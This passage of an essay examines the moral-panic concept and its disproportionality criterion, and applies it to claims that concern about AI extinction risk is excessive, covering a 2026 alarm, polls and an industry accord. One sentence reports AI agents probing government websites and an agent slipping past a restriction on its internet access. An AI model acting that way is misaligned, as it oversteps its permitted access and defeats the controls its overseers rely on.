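# Disproportionality and the charge that concern about AI is excessive

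## What a moral panic is and what the disproportionality criterion says

A moral panic is a widespread alarm about a supposed threat to society that an observer judges exaggerated. The term comes from British sociologists of the late 1960s and early 1970s, who used it for the way newspapers, courts and politicians reacted to unruly young people. Journalists and politicians have since applied it to alarms about drugs, immigration, violent videos and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Anyone who calls an alarm a moral panic accuses the people who share it of overreacting, because the definition requires that the reaction exceed what the actual threat warrants. Sociologists call this requirement the disproportionality criterion.

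### From the mods and rockers to a definition

In the early 1960s, teenagers from two youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers, scuffled at Clacton and other English seaside resorts. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972) focused on the national outcry that followed. He worked from labelling theory, the view that no act is deviant in itself and that researchers should ask who applies the label, and when. According to *Moral Panic Analysis*, Critcher's (2008) review of the field, Cohen found that reporters exaggerated and distorted what had happened, predicted dire consequences if nobody acted, and turned the words "mod" and "rocker" into signs of danger. Parliament toughened a drugs bill it was already considering and brought in a law on criminal damage as a direct response. Cohen called the person or group cast as the villain in such an episode a folk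 devil.

Cohen defined a moral panic as a sequence of events. A condition, episode, person or group "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in a stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and people find ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then disappears, fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. A panic may be forgotten except in folklore, or it may lead to changes in the law.

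The charge of excess comes from the word "panic", since nothing in that sequence refers to proportion. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, points out that Cohen does not define the word in this passage and clearly has its ordinary meaning in mind. Garland takes that meaning from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines panic as a sudden and excessive feeling of alarm that leads to "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety".

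Stuart Hall and four colleagues, including Critcher, made the excess explicit in *Policing the Crisis*, their 1978 book on the British alarm about "mugging", or street robbery. They spoke of a moral panic when the official reaction is "out of all proportion to the actual threat offered", which assumes that somebody can say what the actual threat was. They added two symptoms. Police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors describe the threat in nearly the same words, and the media report sudden increases and novelties beyond anything a sober appraisal would support. They also claimed that street robbery had not increased, which has been much disputed.

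### The five criteria

The checklist that later writers usually cite comes from the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, who published the first edition of their book on the subject in 1994. Critcher and Garland both summarise its five criteria, which are these:

- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying give a measure of it.
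- Hostility: people come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society. Here the folk devil enters.
- Consensus: at least a minimum of agreement exists, across society or within some segment of it, that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
- Disproportionality: the public worries more than it would if its concern were "directly proportional to objective harm".
- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and subsides quickly, though the same issue may come back.

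Garland thinks the list leaves out something Cohen cared about, the sense that the misconduct is a symptom of wider decay. His example is a run of teenage shootings in London in early 2007. Tony Blair, then prime minister, insisted that the killings were not a metaphor for the state of Britain. Alan Duncan, an opposition spokesman, said that authority had collapsed, and cited the country's asthma, premature births and shortage of organ donors as evidence.

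Of the five criteria for a moral panic, only disproportionality implies that the concern is excessive. The other four fit a justified alarm equally well. Suppose a factory poisons a town's water and the town finds out. Concern rises sharply, people come to hate the owners, nearly everybody agrees on who is to blame, and the newspapers drop the story a month after the factory shuts. The case shows concern, hostility, consensus and volatility, but nobody has exaggerated anything. The Points drug-history essay *Meth and Moral Panics, Part Two* argues along these lines that the four criteria do not separate a study of a moral panic from any other good study of how people come to see something as a social problem. On this view, a case without disproportion may still be interesting social history, but it is not a moral panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda themselves wrote that the concept "rests on disproportionality".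 Goode (2008) acknowledges in *Moral panics and disproportionality* that critics like this criterion least, because they say nobody can measure it.

Sociologists apply the term "moral panic" to some reactions to real dangers, though people on both sides of these arguments often hear "panic" as a claim that the danger is imaginary. Cohen says outright that the label does not imply that the thing never happened or that the reaction rests on fantasy. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) distinguish two kinds of case in the second edition of *Moral Panics*. In the first, the evidence points to no threat at all, as with the stories that day-care workers were abusing children in satanic rituals. In the second, the threat is real, but people exaggerate the number of victims, the cost, or the certainty that a small harm will lead to a large one. They put the American alarm about methamphetamine in the second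 group because the drug does real damage, but news reports of "instant addiction" greatly exaggerated it. Showing that a danger is real therefore does not by itself refute the label.

### The three parts of a judgement of proportion

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sentence about concern and objective harm relates a reaction, the size of a threat, and a standard of proportion. The reaction can be stated worry, media coverage, spending, law or other action, by a named group at a named time. The size of the threat is how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The standard of proportion is the rule for how much reaction a threat of a given size warrants. Judging a reaction excessive requires all three, and a mistake about any of them can overturn the judgment.

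The words "directly proportional" suggest a simple formula for the rule. If *R* is the size of the reaction, *T* the size of the threat and *k* the amount of reaction that one unit of threat deserves, then a proportionate reaction is *R* = *kT* and an excessive one is *R* > *kT*. The sentence implies that a threat twice as large deserves twice the concern, but it gives no value for *k*, so it leaves open how much concern either threat deserves.

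One way around the gap is to compare two threats. Goode and Ben-Yehuda borrow a case from the sociologist Barry Glassner. American pundits once called "road rage" a plague, and it worried the public more than drunk driving did, though it killed only a couple of dozen motorists a year, while roughly 16,000 deaths were linked to raised blood-alcohol levels. If deaths are the measure of threat, no single value of *k* can justify both reactions, so at least one of them is wrong. The comparison can't show which, because the public may have worried too much about road rage or far too little about drunk driving.

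Goode argues in the same way about LSD, which caused an outcry in the 1960s. Alcohol caused very little, though it had worse effects on unborn children and a similar power to produce delusions. He concludes that the LSD alarm was a panic. A reader who thinks people in the 1960s worried too little about alcohol could accept all his facts and still hesitate over that conclusion. Cohen separates the two tests, saying that "exaggerated" can mean exaggerated compared with more reliable sources about the thing itself, or compared with other, more serious problems.

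The size of a threat can be hard to judge even when police count the harm. During the 2007 shootings, newspapers could report that murders and gun crime in Britain were falling, which made the outcry look excessive. Garland adds in a footnote that murders had fallen over the last year but had risen over the previous two decades. Whether the alarm was disproportionate therefore depends partly on the period being measured.

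Most of the errors that Points collects from the literature on panics concern the size of a threat. People misjudge how common a behaviour is, how new it is, or how much damage it does. In another type of error, the public worries about one thing and neglects a worse one. The remaining type is a wrong diagnosis, as when people blame a few wicked individuals for a harm with economic causes.

Judging whether a reaction is excessive requires assessing the threat as well as the reaction. Several of Goode's clues to a moral panic describe only the reaction. He suspects a panic when the rhetoric becomes heated, when people use words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "unprecedented", when politicians propose suspending constitutional guarantees, and when activists attach their own causes to the campaign. These are useful grounds for suspicion, but one would also expect to see them in a true emergency.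 Another of his clues, atrocity stories that turn out to be false, is better because someone has to check the stories against events, which means examining the threat.

The standard of proportion gets the least attention of the three. Garland observes that every judgement of excess implies an idea of a well-judged response, which analysts rarely spell out or defend. Sociologists can call an excessive reaction a moral panic, and Cohen later wrote about denial, the failure to react to something that deserves a reaction. According to Garland, sociologists have developed no category for a proportionate reaction.

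Denial matters here because accusing people of complacency has the same structure as accusing them of panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda compare two episodes. In the early twentieth century, American newspapers spread tales of Asian gangs who kidnapped white women into prostitution, and Congress passed a law in 1910, though on their account nobody ever documented a case. A generation later, the Japanese army forced Korean and Chinese women into prostitution for its soldiers, and the Japanese government denied it. Anyone who says that the public worried too much about the gangs, or that the Japanese government acknowledged too little, has to identify a reaction, estimate a threat and apply a standard.

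The following sections first discuss an objection to the whole procedure, that nobody can estimate the size of the threat without assuming the answer. They then cover the reaction, the size of the threat and the standard, in that order.

### An outsider's label

People nearly always use "moral panic" to describe others. Garland calls it an outside observer's category, because the people it describes do not believe they are panicking and would normally contest the word. He also notes that Cohen and his contemporaries sympathised with people whom the authorities had labelled deviant, and that the new term let them label the authorities in return. He calls this "the analyst's revenge on the forces of social reaction".

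Garland finds two messages in the term as those sociologists used it. The factual message is that the problem is smaller than people think and nobody is getting hurt. The moral message is that nobody is doing wrong and the real trouble is people's need to condemn. Evidence about harm bears only on the factual message. A person may accept every figure on how many people take a drug and how many it harms, and still think taking it is wrong.

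Outsiders apply the label, so their sympathies may affect who gets it. Garland remarks that sociologists have seldom applied it to alarms they share. He cites Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about exaggerated menaces and set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet, but ended up trying to raise public concern about it. Garland takes this as a case of moral judgement steering analysis. He may be right, but Jenkins's own explanation is partly factual. Jenkins had believed that the material was rare online, and he found a great deal of it.

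The attacks of 11 September 2001 are stronger evidence for Garland's point. Six months afterwards a journalist asked Jenkins, Goode and another specialist, Joel Best, whether the American reaction was a moral panic. All three declined to call it one, though they granted that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland attributes their refusal partly to real uncertainty about further attacks, but mainly to an unwillingness to express scepticism in front of the bereaved. Within about six years other writers were using the term for the same events.

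By then the phrase had long been in use outside universities. At a British Academy meeting in 2007, Garland reported more than a million search results for it and described it as a stock way of saying "no" to hyperbole. This wider use loses much of the original idea. Goode finds a moral panic without a folk devil hard to imagine, but people now speak of panics about hazards that have no obvious villain. Some sociologists would keep moral panics separate from alarms about such hazards. Sheldon Ungar, whom Garland quotes, reserves "moral panic" for campaigns against the supposed moral failings of weak groups. He puts issues such as nuclear accidents under the heading of the "risk society", where rival interests dispute scientific claims that are hard to settle. Garland thinks this distinction can be drawn too sharply, because alarms that start with health and safety often end by questioning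 how people live.

Concern about advanced AI falls on both sides of that line. Some people worry about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm of comparable scale. Others worry about their jobs, the power and water that data centres use, or harms that AI systems already do, such as fraud, faked images and unfair automated decisions. The villains vary with the concern and include companies, their executives and sometimes the machines. Between 2023 and 2026, commentators called one or more of these concerns a panic, and some used the word for all of them together. Few of these commentators are making a claim about hostility or folk devils. They mean that the concern is larger than the threat, which could be anything from a higher electricity bill to human extinction.

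## When calling a concern excessive begs the question

Anyone who calls concern about AI excessive is also making a claim about how large the threat is. For some concerns, such as the electricity that data centres use, a critic can look up the amount. Nobody can look up the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, and worried and unworried people disagree mostly about that chance. A critic who assumes it is small and concludes that the worry is excessive begs the question, because he assumes what he is supposed to show.

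Sociologists were having this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. Waddington raised it in 1986 against Hall and his colleagues' book on mugging, as did Cornwell and Linders in 2002 over the LSD alarm. According to David, Rohloff and colleagues in *The Idea of Moral Panic*, some scholars then abandoned the concept, while others tried to rebuild it without implying that the people who react are irrational.

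### The objection step by step

Applied to catastrophic AI risk, the objection runs as follows:

1. To call a reaction excessive is to say that it is greater than the actual threat warrants.
2. Whoever says this relies on a premise about how large the threat is.
3. People who worry about catastrophic AI risk and people who call that worry a panic disagree about how large the threat is.
4. A premise that one side rejects cannot settle a dispute unless somebody gives that side a reason to accept it.
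5. Calling the worry excessive is not such a reason.
6. So calling the worry excessive cannot settle the dispute.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition of disproportionality. Step 3 is a claim about particular people, and it is sometimes false. Two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at one per cent and still disagree about whether that justifies halting the work. Their dispute is about the standard of proportion, so an argument about the size of the threat won't resolve it.

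A critic may still have good grounds for calling a concern excessive, but the charge itself is not evidence about the risk. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he worries too much about a lump. If she has the scan, she can show it to him, and it ought to change his mind. If she has no scan, he can fairly ask how she knows. Either way, he learns nothing about the lump from being told that he worries too much. In the same way, a critic with good grounds for thinking AI safe can persuade a worried person with those grounds, and the word "panic" then only describes what both of them have come to believe.

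### Three faults that people run together

People complain of begging the question in three different situations, and only one of them involves a circle.

Suppose a columnist writes that the fear of extinction from AI is a moral panic. A reader asks how she knows that the danger is small. She answers that the fear has all the marks of a panic, such as open letters, apocalyptic language and sudden interest from politicians. The reader points out that people would also write letters and use strong language if the danger were large. She replies that the danger is small because this is a panic. Her argument is circular, because she has used each claim to support the other and given no independent reason for either.

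Published versions of this circular argument usually have more steps. A writer may explain that people fear AI because they are anxious about their jobs, or because they have lost their religion and miss the apocalypse. People usually look for a hidden cause after they have decided that the obvious one, the danger itself, is too small. The explanation can still look like evidence that the danger is not the cause, because it accounts for the fear without mentioning any danger. Garland reports a related complaint from the criminologist Paul Rock, who says that analysts of moral panics often fail to show that the background anxieties exist, or that these anxieties caused the outcry rather than the conduct itself. Rock adds that estimating the anxieties raises the same problems of evidence as estimating the threat. Even a well-documented anxiety would not show that the concern is excessive, since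 a person can fear a dangerous thing for a bad reason.

A critic who relies on a disputed premise does not beg the question if he has an independent argument for it. He might argue, for example, that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone because none of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has done so. The blogger Scott Alexander constructs this argument on his opponents' behalf in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He replies that about a dozen times in the human line, a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one, and each time the earlier one was wiped out. The argument from inventions may well be bad, but it is not circular, because a reader can check the record of inventions without any opinion about AI. If it were a fallacy to rely on a premise that somebody disputes, nobody could argue about anything controversial without committing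 it. The critic goes wrong only if he writes as though everyone had already accepted the premise.

Finally, some people hold that nobody can know how large the threat is. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose essay Alexander was answering, wrote of the long-run effects of AI, "No one can foresee those futures!" Someone who says only this has not begged the question, because he has made no estimate. But without an estimate, he cannot justifiably call the worry excessive. People often overlook this and contradict themselves by saying that nobody knows what AI will do, so all the alarm is a panic.

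### Removing the word

To help tell these cases apart, we can remove "panic" and substitutes such as "hysteria", "hype" and "doom-mongering" from the argument, along with anything that concerns only the motives or temperament of the worried people. We can then check whether what remains gives any reason to think that the harm would be small or unlikely. Nothing remains of the columnist's argument, but the argument from inventions is unchanged because it never depended on the word "panic".

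Calling a concern a "panic" implies both that the threat is smaller than people think and that the people are irrational. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, notes that many scholars of moral regulation had rejected the concept of moral panic because it implies a negative judgement of the second kind. That judgement may be correct, but it isn't evidence about the threat, because irrational people are sometimes in danger.

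The test can be applied to an exchange about the American response to terrorism. In Cato Unbound's *The Death and Rebirth of Common Sense* (2009), Pecastaing wrote of a "collective hysteria" after September 2001. He argued that the government and the media built up the fear together, without organising it and perhaps without knowing they were doing so. Without the word "hysteria", the passage describes how a fear spread, which could also be true of a well-founded fear. Burns, replying to him in Cato Unbound (2009), objected to "hysteria" as a loaded term, though he too criticised the public's response. He said that chronically anxious people had ignored the probabilities of future attacks. That criticism doesn't depend on the word "hysteria". Burns gave no low estimate of those probabilities, but the reader knows which estimate to look for, and a defender of the response could answer him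 with figures.

An argument that passes the test may still be wrong, because the remaining reason may be a poor one, and an argument that fails may still have a true conclusion. For example, the columnist could be right that AI is safe, even though she gave her readers no reason to believe it.

### Whether anyone can know the size of a threat

Simon Watney, who wrote about AIDS and the press in *Policing Desire* (1987), took the objection further and faulted the whole procedure of comparing a reaction with a threat. Points quotes him as saying that theorists of moral panic must always contrast representation with "the arbitration of 'the real'". As Garland paraphrases the point, sociologists who find a reaction out of proportion have measured it against their own representation of how things are, not against reality.

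In terms of the formula in the previous section, an analyst who calls a reaction excessive claims to have found that *R* > *kT*, where *T* is the size of the threat. On Watney's view, the analyst has found only that *R* > *kT*ₐ, where *T*ₐ is her own estimate of the threat. The people she is describing have their own estimate, *T*ₚ, and their reaction may match it exactly, so that *R* = *kT*ₚ. In that case, her charge of excess reflects a disagreement between the two estimates rather than a discovery about their behaviour.

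Watney is right that everybody who compares a reaction with a threat uses somebody's estimate of the threat, but that doesn't make all estimates equally good. The alarm about satanic abuse in day-care centres put people in prison. Jesse Walker's *Panic Attacks* (*Reason*, March 2002) describes one of them, Gerald Amirault, who was then serving a sentence of 30 to 40 years in Massachusetts. No physical evidence corroborated the charges, and the children's accusations included robots, magic wands and a "bad clown" in a "magic room". If there were only competing representations, nobody could say that the jurors had been mistaken about the danger. Garland likewise concludes that without any appeal to facts or reason, whoever has more power wins. The people whom the public wrongly accuses would lose the most.

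Garland himself treats empirical and moral disputes differently. In empirical disputes, he thinks the object of concern can be known with some objectivity. He grants that the extent of a problem is never simply revealed, since people argue over how to define and count it, and that some of these arguments never end. But he holds that sociologists can reach firm or nearly firm conclusions about rates of conduct, material damage "or even the size of a risk". In moral disputes, he thinks differing judgements are largely unavoidable.

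The size of a threat depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, so it can raise both kinds of question. Suppose machines came to do nearly all paid work and everyone still had enough to live on. Economists might one day agree about how likely this is, but they could still disagree about how bad it would be, because some people would see a liberation and others the end of a decent life. By contrast, nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so most of the disagreement is about how likely it is, which is the kind of question Garland says has answers.

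Sheldon Ungar thought that an analyst could judge proportion in cases like the mods and rockers, where broken windows could be counted, but not in the case of technological hazards. As Cavanagh (2007) reports in *Taxonomies of anxiety*, Ungar argued that risks always concern the future and that claims about them are contradictory, ambiguous and impossible to verify, so it makes no sense to call them exaggerated or distorted. One of Ungar's cases was nuclear power, and his argument applies equally well to concern about catastrophic AI risk.

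Ungar is right that nobody can count the victims of an accident that has not happened. But people can have evidence about a future event without being able to verify it. Someone in the 1970s who feared that a nuclear power station would explode like an atomic bomb was exaggerating, and physicists could explain why. They were much less sure how often a reactor core would melt. Both fears were about the future, but people knew more about the first danger than the second. By Ungar's argument, nobody could call a technological risk exaggerated or understated, yet people who campaign about such risks often call them understated.

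Cavanagh doubts that alarms divide so neatly. She studied British fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000. The alarm over child abuse had a classic folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but newspapers also blamed service providers, pornographers and governments. Other fears were about internet addiction and the breakdown of communities. Some of these claims concerned present conduct, which the police could investigate, and others were forecasts. Concern about AI is mixed in the same way. A claim about how much fraud criminals now commit with AI needs different evidence from a claim about human extinction, even when the same person makes both in one speech.

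### The reaction to 11 September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, specialists in moral panics had to judge the reaction before anyone knew the size of the threat. Garland says that the three whom Reason interviewed all refused to call it a moral panic, but their answers were more mixed. Philip Jenkins saw no disproportionate fear and added, "we may not be as frightened as we should be." Joel Best thought that the public and the government had kept calm, and saw signs of panic only in the round-the-clock news coverage. Erich Goode saw several features of a classic moral panic. Hospitals and the police had received thousands of false reports of anthrax, some prompted by talcum powder and guacamole, and many people treated Muslims and Arabs in general as the enemy. He was "not convinced one way or the other" about whether the fear was exaggerated, and thought another attack, perhaps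 a major one, was almost certain.

Goode had evidence for hostility and for false alarms, and he withheld judgement on the one criterion that required knowing the size of the threat. Garland thinks that tact was the main thing holding the three back, and suspects that they saw the label as "analytically appropriate but ethically taboo". This may be partly true. But Garland lists disproportionality among the features that the reaction clearly had, while also saying that nobody in early 2002 was sure about the scale of the danger. If nobody was sure, it is hard to see how he can know that the label was appropriate then.

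Later writers did call the reaction a panic, and some of them had reasons. The political scientist John Mueller, writing for the Cato Institute in 2004, argued that shocking attacks often have no successors. In 1982 somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, and killed seven people. The case led to 125,000 print stories and cost the manufacturer more than a billion dollars, but hardly anyone copied the crime. Mueller conceded that extreme events are sometimes repeated, since an even worse war followed the First World War, and the September 11 attacks were a second attempt on the World Trade Center. His argument is open to dispute, but it bears on the likelihood of further attacks and doesn't depend on calling the reaction a panic.

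The New Republic's *Overblown*, a review of Mueller's later book of that name, compares the fewer than three thousand people who died in the September 11 attacks with the roughly forty thousand who die on American roads every year. This comparison is easier to remember but less useful, because people in the autumn of 2001 were afraid of what might come next, including biological weapons, and the number already dead was not a measure of how likely that was.

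No attack on that scale followed in the United States, which suggests that the danger was smaller than Goode had thought. It doesn't prove this, because an event with an even chance of happening fails to happen half the time, and new precautions may have prevented one. Nor does a low estimate made in 2008 show that people overreacted in October 2001, when they had only the evidence available then. An analyst who calls the 2001 reaction excessive has to say whether she means that it exceeded the threat as it later appeared, or the threat as a sensible person would have estimated it at the time.

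### What the objection does not show

Pointing out that a critic has begged the question shows only that one argument against the worry fails. Some people go on as if it also showed the worry to be justified, but the threat may still be tiny, and the worry excessive, for reasons the critic did not give.

Calling a reaction "proportionate" or "complacent" also requires a premise about the size of the threat. When Jenkins cautiously said that Americans might not be frightened enough, he too was judging a reaction against a danger that nobody had measured. Similarly, David and colleagues say that some scholars may be reluctant to call the outcry over the banking crisis or climate change a moral panic, because they regard these as real problems and think that people are, if anything, reacting too little. These scholars may be right about both, but they would need an estimate of each danger to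 show it.

Worried people can also argue in a circle. A campaigner might say that anyone who understood AI would be afraid of it. If someone names a computer scientist who is not afraid, the campaigner answers that her calm shows she can't have understood it. The test of removing the word applies here too. A warning about AI passes if it still contains a reason to think the harm is large or likely after "complacent", "asleep" and "in denial" are deleted.

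Some judgements of excess do not depend on the size of the threat, so the objection does not apply to them. Walker describes how federal agents, police and bomb experts blocked the streets of an East Texas neighbourhood over a strange device in a family's mailbox. It was a flashlight that an eight-year-old had made for school, and the officials confiscated it even after learning this. The confiscation was pointless regardless of the size of the terrorist threat. Walker made a similar argument about the surveillance powers that Congress rushed through that autumn. He said the intelligence agencies had received several warnings before the attacks but had failed to put them together because their bureaucracies worked badly with one another. If he was right, wider powers to collect information were a poor remedy, however many terrorists there were.

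A critic of an AI regulation can avoid begging the question about the size of the threat by showing that the rule would not reduce the danger, or by accepting the worried person's own estimate of the danger and arguing that the rule would still cost too much. Both arguments are about particular measures, so someone who accepts them may reasonably keep worrying and ask for a better measure.

### Inferring safety from ignorance

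Alexander used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for treating a threat as small because nobody knows how large it is. In his summary, the person who commits it argues that because the situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. He was writing against Cowen, who had published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution in March 2023.

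Cowen's argument is better than the summary. He says that nearly all living Americans have lived without any truly radical change in technology, and that AI is about to end this. He adds that nobody had much idea of what would follow when people began to use printing or fossil fuels, and that nobody is good at predicting such things now. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) describes his targets as people who make broad judgements about whether the new technology will be good or bad, so they include confident optimists.

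Cowen then gives a reason for distrusting pessimists in particular. He argues that because it is easier to destroy than to create, it is easier to tell a story in which everything ends than one in which everything continues to hold together. People who reason about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, whatever the truth is. He calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other particular future anyone can imagine. He adds that going ahead with fire was good on the whole, and concludes that society should take the plunge with AI and already has.

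Alexander tries out several ways of turning this into an argument for a low probability. One is the argument from past inventions, which he answers with his count of successor species. Another is that extinction is only one of, say, a hundred outcomes, and so has a one per cent chance. In reply, he asks readers to imagine that astronomers have seen an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us or convert us to their religion, and anyone with enough imagination could extend the list until "they kill everyone" had a share of less than half a per cent, without learning anything about the aliens.

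He also considers the rule that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. He recalls the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors said there was no evidence it spread between people. They meant that nobody had yet studied the question, but they treated this as a reason to relax.

Cowen's remark that every future is distant fails for a similar reason. Any future described in enough detail is improbable, even the one that happens, but extinction is the outcome of many such futures. If there were a thousand detailed futures, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, and two hundred of them ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 20 per cent.

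Cowen's point about pessimists is harder to dismiss. If stories of ruin are easy to invent, being able to tell many of them is weak evidence, and a person who has relied on them should lower her estimate of the risk. How much lower depends on her starting estimate and her other evidence. But Cowen gives no estimate to which this correction could apply. According to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he has said elsewhere that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. Someone could say that and still think the chance is quite high, just as a person about to toss a coin isn't convinced that it will land heads.

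Alexander concludes that Cowen should name a probability and argue for it, as he does with his own figure of 33 per cent. He goes further and says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. This works for his example, "are bloxors greeblic?", whose words mean nothing, but it does not work for AI. A person who claimed total uncertainty would have to give a 50 per cent probability that AI will kill everyone by disease, 50 per cent that it will kill everyone by war, and 50 per cent that it will make everyone healthy and rich. At most one of these can happen, yet the probabilities add up to 150 per cent. A worried person who concludes that the odds are even because nobody knows makes the same mistake as someone who concludes that all will be well because nobody knows.

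## Deciding whose reaction is being judged

An analyst can't compare a reaction with a threat until she has decided which reaction she means. Prospect, a British magazine, wrote in 2026 of a "current panic" about the claim that AI might wipe out humanity. The article mentions a researcher who resigned, newspapers that covered his resignation heavily, a television presenter who said "Wow. Oh my god", and politicians who scrambled to respond. Evidence that the presenter overreacted would not show that the politicians did.

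Her choice of measure matters as much as her choice of group. Stated worry, how people rank that worry against their other concerns, news coverage, law and spending can differ so much that critics who call the concern excessive and campaigners who call it feeble can usually each find a measure that supports them. The United States in the autumn of 2026 is a good example, because pollsters asked about AI repeatedly before the congressional elections of 3 November.

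### The alarm of September 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He was 27 and had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post on X, in which he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI smarter than any person.

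Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", though this does not show that it is well founded.

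These were the loudest statements of the month but not the whole reaction, though a critic could mistake them for it. Coxon encouraged that mistake by writing as though everyone who builds AI "earnestly" thinks it could wipe out humanity before 2030, when only some of them do. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not Anthropic's, and that he later described the risk from today's models as low. He did not claim that present chatbots could kill everybody, so a critic who says they can't is not rebutting him.

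Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Coxon said executives and researchers restrain themselves in public and speak more candidly in private. Outsiders cannot easily check his claim. If he is right, anyone who judges the AI companies by their public statements will underestimate how worried their staff are.

### What the worried people asked for

People who share a worry often want different things done about it. Coxon called for more coordination among companies and raised the possibility of temporarily limiting further increases in AI capabilities. Hubinger kept his job. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and proposed a bill to ban the development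 of superintelligence.

Someone can think the ban excessive without giving any reason to doubt Hubinger's worry. They could put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still oppose the ban because they thought other countries would ignore it. Coxon says that people at Anthropic reason similarly: they understand the stakes very well, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology first. So the same estimate of the danger leads Coxon to resign and his former colleagues to carry on. A critic who judges the worry by the bill is judging Sanders's reaction rather than Hubinger's, and should say so.

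### What companies and governments did

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) attributes it to the warnings from current and former staff. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it.

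Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to AI agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had slipped past a restriction on its internet access on 20 September. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to what its own systems had done, although an analyst might easily count the pause as part of the response to Coxon because it came a fortnight after his resignation.

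Legislators did much less. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that politicians as far apart as Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, had called for federal action, but little had come of it. Trump favoured fast development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. In Britain, a government spokesperson told CBS News that the AI Security Institute would continue to test powerful models for the state.

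On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An analyst could cite it as evidence of alarm, because a president and six rival companies rarely sign a document about superintelligence, or as evidence of calm, because nobody who signed it has to do anything. Calm is the better reading if the reaction being judged is law. Analysts who count bills and promises as laws overstate the reaction.

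### How worried people say they are

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Blaze Media's summary, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of this, and 26 per cent saw a moderate risk.

Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on this poll, but the respondents were estimating a risk and did not say they were terrified. Their answers describe *T*ₚ, the size of the threat as they see it, and an analyst who wants to know *R* would need to ask a different question. A person may think that smoking carries a significant risk of killing them and still smoke. The headline's majority is also the sum of three answers, 63 per cent in total, and the most common of the three was "moderate". The Express Tribune's *Majority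 of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) makes a different mistake in its subheading, which says that about two-thirds of respondents "warn of moderate risk". Only 26 per cent chose that answer, and 37 per cent chose a stronger one.

Other polls did ask about worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Such questions are easy to agree with because saying yes means giving nothing up. A Quinnipiac University poll a week later included a trade-off, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, though most respondents would not expect the slowdown to hurt them.

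The wording of a question affects how drastic the public seems. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. When Reuters/Ipsos asked about slowing it down, 55 per cent called this a good thing and 13 per cent a bad one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who sound alarmed are therefore asking for less than the halt that a critic might call hysterical.

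It is also unclear how much the September alarm changed people's minds. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. In a sample of that size, chance can move the figure by nearly three points in either direction, so the rise may not be real. Yet 69 per cent of the same respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The question about society covered AI's present effects, and fear of extinction may have risen more.

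### How high people rank the worry

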